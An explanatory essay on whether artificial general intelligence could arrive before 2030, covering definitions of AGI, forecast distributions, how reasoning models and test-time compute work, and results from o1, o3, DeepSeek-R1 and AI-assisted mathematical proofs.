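# Could artificial general intelligence arrive before 2030? The evidence from reasoning models, trends and forecasts

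## What is being forecast, and how reasoning models work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Thirty years ago only a few researchers talked about building it, but several of the largest AI companies now say it is their goal. Predicted dates for its arrival come from surveys, forecasting groups and prediction markets. Most of those dates have moved closer since 2023, and some now fall before 2030.

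Much of the shift followed a change in how companies build AI. Until about 2024, they improved their systems mainly by training larger ones on more text. They then learned to train systems to work through a problem in writing before answering, and to get better answers by giving them more time to do so. People disagree about whether this method can lead to AGI within a few years. Some also disagree, often without noticing, about what exactly they are forecasting.

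### From predicting text to working through problems

All the systems discussed here start from a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The model takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and English averages about 1.3 tokens per word. To produce an answer, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

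The parameters get their values in stages, which Benjamin Todd describes in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours (March 2025, revised October 2026). In pretraining, the model predicts missing pieces of text from the internet, and a program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This happens trillions of times. Performance has risen fairly steadily with every tenfold increase in the computing used. By Todd's figures, that computing has grown more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms have made each unit of it three times as effective each year, so "effective compute", the product of the two, has grown about twelvefold a year.

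Pretraining yields a base model, which knows a great deal and is awkward to use, because it continues a text in whatever way the internet might have continued it. Developers correct this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. For the first successful chatbots the reward came from people, who rated answers by how helpful they found them. Reasoning models depend on a different source of reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that a program can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks without any human opinion: whether a sum is right, a proof valid, or a piece of software able to pass its tests. Training on such verifiable tasks goes roughly like this:

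1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. It writes a chain of thought, meaning its intermediate steps in ordinary text, and then a final answer.
3. The program checks the answer. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one earns nothing.
4. The parameters shift so that the kind of text that led to a right answer becomes more likely.
5. The cycle repeats with many attempts at many problems.

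Chains of thought are older than this kind of training. *OPERA* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Wei and colleagues got models to solve more problems by prompting them to write out their steps. This helps because each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text serves as scratch paper. Reinforcement learning trains models to reason this way, usually with a reward based only on whether the final answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this reward is enough in mathematics and programming, and that models trained this way begin to check and correct their own work although nobody trained them to do so.

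The method works only if the model sometimes reaches a right answer, because otherwise it earns no reward to learn from. On a 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes correctly in about 12% of attempts, compared with about 82% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. Before 2023, base models were mostly too unreliable to learn this way, which explains why the method didn't arrive sooner. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched many of its results with DeepSeek-R1, which it released as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters.

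A model that reasons in writing can reason for longer by using more computing each time somebody runs it. This is usually called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computing used in training. It can go into one long chain of thought, or into many separate attempts at the same problem, from which a vote or an automatic checker picks the answer. Todd estimates that a person thinking for an hour gets through roughly 10,000 tokens, which is about what o1 could usefully produce on one question. In 2026 OpenAI's models used more than 100 billion tokens to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. At 10,000 tokens an hour, that is over 1,100 years of nonstop thinking. This matters for forecasts because somebody willing to pay enough can get a result years before it becomes cheap, so AI may be able to do a task long before it is worth using for that task.

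An agent is a reasoning model with a memory and with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Given a goal, the agent makes a plan and takes a step with one of its tools. It then saves the result to memory, revises the plan, and repeats the process until it reaches the goal or the goal proves impossible. Reinforcement learning can also train agents, as long as there is a way to check whether they succeeded.

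### Where forecasters draw the line

Forecasters have not agreed on what would count as AGI. Todd's definition is much less exact than the one in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts and practised forecasters. AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in its survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, mostly avoids the word AGI because people mean different things by it. It instead uses a series of narrower milestones, set out in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and worded more plainly in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

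| Milestone | Source | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 80,000 Hours | A system does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | A system on the market beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. |
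| HLMI | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI. |
| Superintelligence | AI Futures Project | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI is as far above the best humans as twice the distance from the median professional to the best humans. |

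Two forecasters who expect the same system could give dates for AGI that are decades apart, because they define AGI differently. Suppose a system goes on sale in 2029 that beats a top-tenth professional on 92% of the tasks in every office occupation, including software, and costs three times as much to run as the person it replaces. It meets the LEAP definition and probably Todd's, and an AI company might well prefer it to its engineers. It is not HLMI, because it costs more than a worker, loses on the remaining 8% of tasks and cannot do manual work such as plastering a wall. It is also far from superintelligence. If it cost six times a human wage to run, or if the developer kept it for its own use, it would not meet the LEAP definition either, even with the same abilities.

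The labels are also used inconsistently. HLMI in the table is a demanding standard, but an older survey used the same term for machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Todd moves between "almost all cognitive tasks" and "most remote work tasks", and AI might not reach both in the same year. The automated coder milestone is also easy to misread. It compares AI working alone with humans working alone, so a company could reach it while its engineers still had something useful to add.

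Something close to the imagined case happened in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had named a definition or a test. The society checked Astra's results on a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. Scores ranged from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and nobody had run Astra on some of the other tests. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) adds that breadth and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general but not very good, so AGI arrived several years ago under a definition that requires only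 breadth.

Critics see this confusion as a reason to drop the term. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that it has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly serve the business interests of those who offer them. That criticism is fair for announcements such as Huang's, but much weaker against a definition like LEAP's, which specifies a percentile, a share of tasks and a price, so a system could clearly fail to meet it.

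Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, though software spreads faster than wiring. The term "transformative AI" belongs to the last stage, since it means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. But Sarma and colleagues also find that careful definitions remove only part of the disagreement, since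 people with similar training who use the same data and definition still reach very different conclusions.

### How to read a forecast

A serious forecast spreads probability over many years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened, and the 25% date is the year by which they think there is a 25% chance, so neither is a prediction that the event will happen in that particular year.

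A forecast with a median of 2035 can therefore still give AGI a substantial chance of arriving before 2030. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 might give AGI an 8.3% chance of arriving in each coming year if it has not arrived already. The total probability would then be 23% by the start of 2030 and 50% by the start of 2035. A forecaster who thinks the next few years are unusually favourable would put more than 23% before 2030 and could keep the same median.

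Forecasts tend to be lopsided, with a long tail of late dates. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085, though he has since moved his forecast earlier. A straight line between the first two points gives about a 30% chance before 2030. Quoting only "2032" would leave out both that chance of an early arrival and the 10% chance that the milestone is still not reached by 2085.

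Many dates are also conditional. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The panel's forecasts of 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 apply only if that happens. Multiplying them by 80% gives an overall probability of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall probability does not reach 50% until some years after 2050. Multiplying one group median by another is only approximate, but it is much closer than ignoring the 80%. The AI Futures Project's later updates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates would be too early if governments or companies deliberately slowed it down.

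### The argument for an early date, and the main reply

Todd's case for AGI by 2030 rests on four trends that he expects to keep improving AI until at least 2028. Companies are pretraining larger base models, using more reinforcement learning to teach them to reason, letting them think for longer about each problem, and building better agents around them. These improvements build on each other, because a better base model gets more steps right, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to work with, and a model that reasons more reliably can work for longer as an agent before it goes wrong. Todd argues that if these trends continue, AI will be able to complete projects of several months on its own by the end of the decade. This could happen sooner if AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own development.

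He also thinks the trends cannot hold for long, because chips, electric power and trained researchers all look likely to run short around 2030. By then, either AI will be useful enough to overcome the shortages or progress will slow. He therefore considers AGI unusually likely to arrive in the next few years. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, make a weaker claim, that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

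In the main reply, which Todd presents as the strongest case against his own view, sceptics accept nearly all of this for problems with checkable answers. AI may well become superhuman at mathematics and well-specified programming. This is easy to concede now, because in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But most jobs consist largely of other things, such as deciding what is worth building, working with colleagues over months, or judging a situation from years of context. Nobody can check the results of this work quickly, so reinforcement learning has little to reward, and the internet holds few records of how people do it. On this view, AI becomes a superb tool, but people still limit how much work gets done. If coding takes up half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer gets through only about 1.8 times as much work,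 because the other half takes as long as before.

Todd answers that the line between checkable and messy work is not so firm. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning although nobody seems to have trained it on law. Judging a business plan is easier than writing one, so AI can supply rough grades where no exact check exists. He grants that the spillover so far amounts to "at least a bit", and that AI started from a lower level in messy work than in mathematics. He and the sceptic can therefore agree about everything reasoning models have done so far and still disagree about 2030, because they differ on how much of a skill learned on checkable problems carries over to other work.

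## Experiments that give a model more computing while it answers

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to have the model write a longer chain of thought, which lets it try a second method when the first fails or go back and find a mistake. But the model has to write the chain in order, so a chain a thousand times as long takes about a thousand times as long to finish. The other methods avoid this delay by running many copies of the model at once.

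Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a certain problem each time it tries. If it tries 100 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. A program that checks answers without error can then pick out a correct one, so the model and checker together almost always solve the problem. Without such a checker, the usual method is to choose the most common answer. The right answer appears about five times in 100 attempts, which is enough if the 95 wrong attempts are spread over dozens of answers, but not if 20 of them make the same mistake. In that case, running the model 10,000 times would only make the wrong answer more certain to be chosen.

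The 5% has to be the chance of solving that one problem. A model could also average 5% on a test by always solving one problem in twenty and never solving the others, and its score would then still be 5% after 100 attempts. Nobody can work out in advance which case applies, so researchers have had to measure it.

Agents in a team can also divide up a problem, exchange messages and build on one another's partial results, whereas the attempts in a vote are made independently. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, says the main reason for using teams is speed, since nobody wants to wait three years for a reply. He thinks a team uses computing less efficiently than one long chain of reasoning would, because no single agent has all the context. He also admits that there is not much good science on teams of thousands of agents.

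### Trading training for time to think

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), an Epoch AI report that predates reasoning models, estimated how much a developer could reduce training computing, without losing performance, by using more computing for each answer. Sampling repeatedly and filtering out bad attempts cut training computing by a factor of ten but used about 30 times as much computing per answer. Combining techniques could extend this tradeoff to a factor of 100 or 1,000. Where a program could check attempts with little computing, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a developer might cut training computing by a factor of 1,000 in exchange for a millionfold increase per answer, though they expected few economically important tasks to allow this. They concluded that better versions of the public models probably existed already and were too expensive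 to offer to everyone.

The estimate has held up fairly well. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at models answering GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with a tenth as much computing had to use about 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,000, or about 14 times as many. Past a certain point, more tokens could not make up for less training.

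In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest form of repeated sampling, in which a model tries the same problem many times and no attempt builds on another. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. They used three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems.

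| Task | Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Lite) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| School competition mathematics (MATH) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

With 250 attempts, a much weaker model overtook the best system at the time, which solved 43% of the software faults in a single attempt. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for about $11 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. After *k* attempts, coverage was roughly exp(*a·k^b*), where *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. On most tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds a similar number of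 percentage points over a wide range.

Repeated sampling helps when a model can sometimes solve a problem, but does little when the model lacks the ability. With a 15.9% chance of fixing every software fault, the DeepSeek model would have fixed practically all of them in 250 attempts. It fixed 56%, so its chance on many of the others must have been close to zero. Models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts, possibly because their training data contained little code. The 57% in the last row probably overstates the model's ability, since a very small model that tries 10,000 times will get some short numerical answers right by luck.

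The paper's most important experiment for this section tested a model without an automatic checker. When a Llama model made 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the right answers without looking them up, using a vote, a second model trained to score answers, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. Automatic checkers also had faults. For 11.3% of the software problems, the tests gave different verdicts on the same solution at different times, and for 35 of 122 contest problems they rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

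Less than a week later, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how best to use a fixed amount of computing on one question. They sorted 500 problems from MATH into five levels of difficulty by how often a version of Google's PaLM 2 model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They trained one copy of the model to revise its own answers. They also trained a verifier to score every step of a solution, so that a search program could extend promising partial solutions and drop the others. Revising tended to work better on easier problems, where the first attempt usually took the right general approach, while harder problems needed fresh attempts or a search. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of plain repeated sampling with about a quarter of the computing. That figure leaves out the computing used for the 2,048 attempts per problem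 that established the difficulty.

The same team compared the small model, given extra time to think, with a model 14 times larger that answered straight away, keeping the total computing equal. The small model often won on easy and medium problems. On the hardest ones, extra thinking barely helped, and the computing was better used to train the larger model. This fits with the zeros in the Pythia results.

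Later studies have found the same pattern with better models. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on 500 competition problems when it used a well-chosen method and a good verifier. For *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no single method was always best. But for each type of model, the best method's score kept rising as the amount of computing increased.

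### OpenAI's o1 and o3

The models in those experiments had little or no training in long reasoning, whereas OpenAI's o1 was trained for it. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a chart showing that o1's accuracy rose in nearly a straight line as it used more computing on each question. The questions came from the AIME, a competition for the strongest mathematics students in American high schools. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of them. o1 solved 74% with one answer per question, 83% when the final answer was chosen by a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000.

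The same vote of 64 helped much less on GPQA Diamond than on AIME. According to the appendix to that announcement, it raised o1's GPQA score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and the score on the biology questions fell slightly. This is probably because GPQA is multiple-choice, so a model that gets a question wrong will tend to pick the same wrong option each time, while an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers scatter.

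OpenAI also gave the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics to a version of o1 with extra programming training. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The model was the same in both cases, and the only change was how often it could check its answers with the contest's grading program.

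Three months later OpenAI tested its next model, o3, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. GPT-4o had scored 5%. François Chollet, who created the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (statement reposted by Willison, 2024). The extra computing cut the error rate roughly in half.

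Both scores should be discounted somewhat. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the test's public practice puzzles, and that ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI later sold scored much lower, with 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one, according to The Decoder. The December scores therefore came from a specially prepared model that used a very large computing budget and that customers could not buy in 2025.

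### What a straight line on these charts costs

The horizontal axis of OpenAI's o1 chart is logarithmic, which means that equal distances along it stand for equal multiples of computing, such as 1, 10 and 100. A straight line on such an axis has the form

accuracy = *a* + *b* · log10(computing).

Solving for computing gives computing = 10^((accuracy − *a*)/*b*), so each additional percentage point multiplies the computing needed by the same factor. On the o1 chart, accuracy rose from around 20% to around 80% with a hundredfold increase in computing, or about 30 points for every tenfold increase. If the computing for a score of 20% costs $1 per question, then 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100.

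The philosopher Toby Ord thinks many people misread these charts. His essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, points out that an exponentially rising use of computing is typical of brute force, which means repeating a basic method many times. The curves in *Large Language Monkeys* come from brute force, and between about 20% and 80% they look much like o1's. Ord guesses that o1 does better than repeated attempts, but outsiders cannot tell how much better because OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its computing axis. He would be more impressed by a steeper line, or by one that levels off at a higher score.

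Ord's criticism of the o3 result concerns its cost. By the figures available in January 2025, the expensive setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord estimated that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold gap would take five years to close. On that view, o3 showed what would be affordable in 2030, and the jump from o1 did not represent three months of ordinary progress. In April 2025 ARC Prize raised its estimate for the cheap setting from $20 to $200 per puzzle. Ord (2025) took this to mean that the expensive setting had cost about $30,000. That makes the gap ten-thousandfold, which would take between six and seven years to close at the same rate.

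Prices for a given level of ability seem to have fallen faster than Ord assumed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay extending his argument, very roughly estimates that they fall by a factor of five to ten each year. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score around 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens, and although each token was more expensive, the total cost was about a third of what it had been. Chips had become cheaper, and models had learned to reason in fewer words. Companies had also used distillation, which trains small models to imitate the written reasoning of large ones.

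Even so, the two positions are closer than they look. If prices fell by a factor of five to ten each year, the gap on the ARC puzzles would close in four to six years instead of six or seven. Epoch AI also grants that distilled models tend to be brittle and do best on benchmarks, so some of the fall in price may not apply to other work. A system that cost a thousand times as much as a person would exceed the LEAP panel's price limit, but people could still have reason to buy a single answer from it if that answer were worth millions of dollars.

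An expensive answer can also become training material. 80,000 Hours describes a cycle called iterated distillation and amplification:

1. A company runs its model for a long time on many problems, which gives better answers than the model would produce quickly. This is the amplification.
2. The company trains a new model on those answers, so that it gives nearly the same ones at once.
3. It then runs the new model for a long time, and the answers improve again.

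DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go in this way within days, without records of human games. It searched through possible moves to find better ones than the network's first guess, and training then taught the network to guess those moves directly. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won, so results can be checked perfectly. If long answers can only be chosen by a vote, the new model would also learn the popular mistakes. Ord's exponential costs are therefore most serious for work that nobody can check, because some of the spending on checkable work also helps produce a better model.

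### From test questions to open problems

Results in mathematics show how much progress this approach has made, because a proof is either valid or invalid. Proofs written in the computer language Lean are precise enough for a program to check every step.

Models improved quickly on test questions. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) traces their progress from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to be too hard for AI models. Its easiest quarter resembles olympiad problems, and its hardest quarter would normally need a specialist in the relevant branch of mathematics. o1 solved almost none of it, but in December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25%. Epoch then added a harder set, Tier 4, and GPT-6 Astra solved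 nearly all of it in September 2026, just over a year after the set was released. Epoch has since collected 50 problems that no human has solved, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. AI had solved six of them by September 2026.

In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues described an agent that proposes proof strategies and uses Lean to check each step. It solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). The method is repeated sampling with a nearly perfect checker, using a model much better at mathematics than the ones from 2024.

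The Navier–Stokes problem was a much bigger target. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a version of the problem that the prize rules accept. On 1 September 2026 the company's staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set teams of agents to work on all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it doesn't. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to settle the same question for a fluid without viscosity, which is an easier problem. The staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that result, and used another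 AI tool to share each group's best ideas with the rest.

A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced a proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens. One agent writing at the same average pace would have needed about 100 years, so getting an answer within a week required many agents working at once. Executives told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone would have cost about $6.5 million.

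The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the solution reached in those 88 hours built on an approach pioneered by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that it also followed a method similar to one that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work. Whether or not the accusation is true, people had already found a promising approach, and OpenAI had used a rumour to decide where to spend its money.

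A month later OpenAI released results on a less carefully chosen set of problems. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems, and the next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That would be an extraordinary record for a human mathematician, since many of the problems had been open for decades, but the model made no progress on the other 91% with this amount of computing.

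On the day o1 came out, Noam Brown asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (*o1*, 2024). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but improved a long-standing bound on a related question. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

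The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams suspects is more than humans have ever written in the language (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day. Alpöge also contributed substantially. He started the search on an easier version of the problem, then moved it to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the proof took, an omission that Grey Enlightenment considers central to the story (*You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026). Without that figure, nobody can plot the result against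 the computing used or tell how much of the step from August to November came from a better model and how much from more computing.

The result makes it harder to suspect, as someone still could after Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts, that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, argues that this explanation no longer works because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He expects the methods to carry over to anything with a definite test.

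### Explanations, and questions nobody has asked

A checker confirms that a proof is right without helping anyone understand it. A week after OpenAI published its 166-page Navier–Stokes solution, Aaronson thought that probably no human had read and understood it. The Riemann proof is even harder to understand. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians want proofs partly for the ideas in them, and so far they have found few they can use in the Riemann proof.

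In his essay *Mathematics Is More than Proof*, which Patel quotes, Ord writes that AI systems are starting to automate proving, but that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that a great deal is possible without that ability, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without it. He also concedes that progress has been greater in some parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples, and the Navier–Stokes result is of that kind. The Riemann proof, which came a week after Patel's essay, is different because it had to cover infinitely many cases with a general argument. But Riemann had asked the question 167 years earlier, so the proof doesn't show that AI can ask powerful questions.

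More test-time compute doesn't obviously help with posing questions. A model can write 10,000 conjectures overnight, and one of them may be as fruitful as Riemann's, but no program can identify it, and mathematicians may need decades to learn which ones are fruitful. The Llama model has the same problem on MATH, where it generates the right answer but has no way to identify it. Good answers are also hard to identify in much ordinary work. In a blind comparison run by OpenAI, people strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

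How long this limit lasts depends on whether models can learn to judge answers that no program can check. The scoring models that failed to pick out right answers on MATH dated from mid-2024, and there is evidence that better ones can do more. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to right answers on easier school problems and found over 90% of them sound, so a good judge would have had sound reasoning to recognize. Six weeks later OpenAI's scoring function, choosing among 1,000 of o1's answers, beat the vote on the AIME by ten percentage points. Still, every AIME problem has a known answer, which developers can use to train a judge. For a business plan or a new field of mathematics, they would have to find another way to teach it to recognize good work.

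## Experiments in training models to reason

For problems with known answers, developers can teach a model to reason with little more than an answer key. Most companies keep their methods secret, but DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned purely by reinforcement learning and had no human examples of reasoning to imitate. Each training step went as follows:

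1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning before each final answer.
2. A program scored every answer by fixed rules, with one reward for a correct result and another for keeping the reasoning and the final answer in their proper places.
3. The program compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The parameters shifted to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

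The advantage is

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of 16. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, the others earn 0, and all of them have the proper format. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success pulls harder on the parameters than a common one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

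The update in step 4 maximises the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − βD.

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function holds ρ within a set range, so a few lucky answers can't change the model drastically in one step. D measures how much the model differs from a recent copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

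DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, producing 5.3 million answers to about 208,000 different questions. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, the high-school competition on which OpenAI tested o1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored lower. The answers also grew longer during training, although the rules did not reward length, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the token limit late in training, so some of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

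R1-Zero's reasoning was unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek made R1, the model it released for general use, by starting with a few thousand readable examples and alternating reinforcement learning with training to imitate good answers. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly less accurate.

Some of these gains do not reflect better reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training runs mostly taught a model to put its answers in the required format. Another 2,000 steps produced a smaller gain in reasoning, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking that ignored format.

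### New ability or better use of old ability

Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model has already produced, so it may be selecting among abilities the model gained in pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models' coverage before and after training, with the same number of attempts at each problem. It used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

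The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model's solve rate after 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained counterpart's. In another run, training raised one-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

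A made-up case shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 40% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90%, but the model stops using the unusual approach that B requires and never solves B again. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 20.5% to 45%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

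Lucky guesses can't explain much of the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

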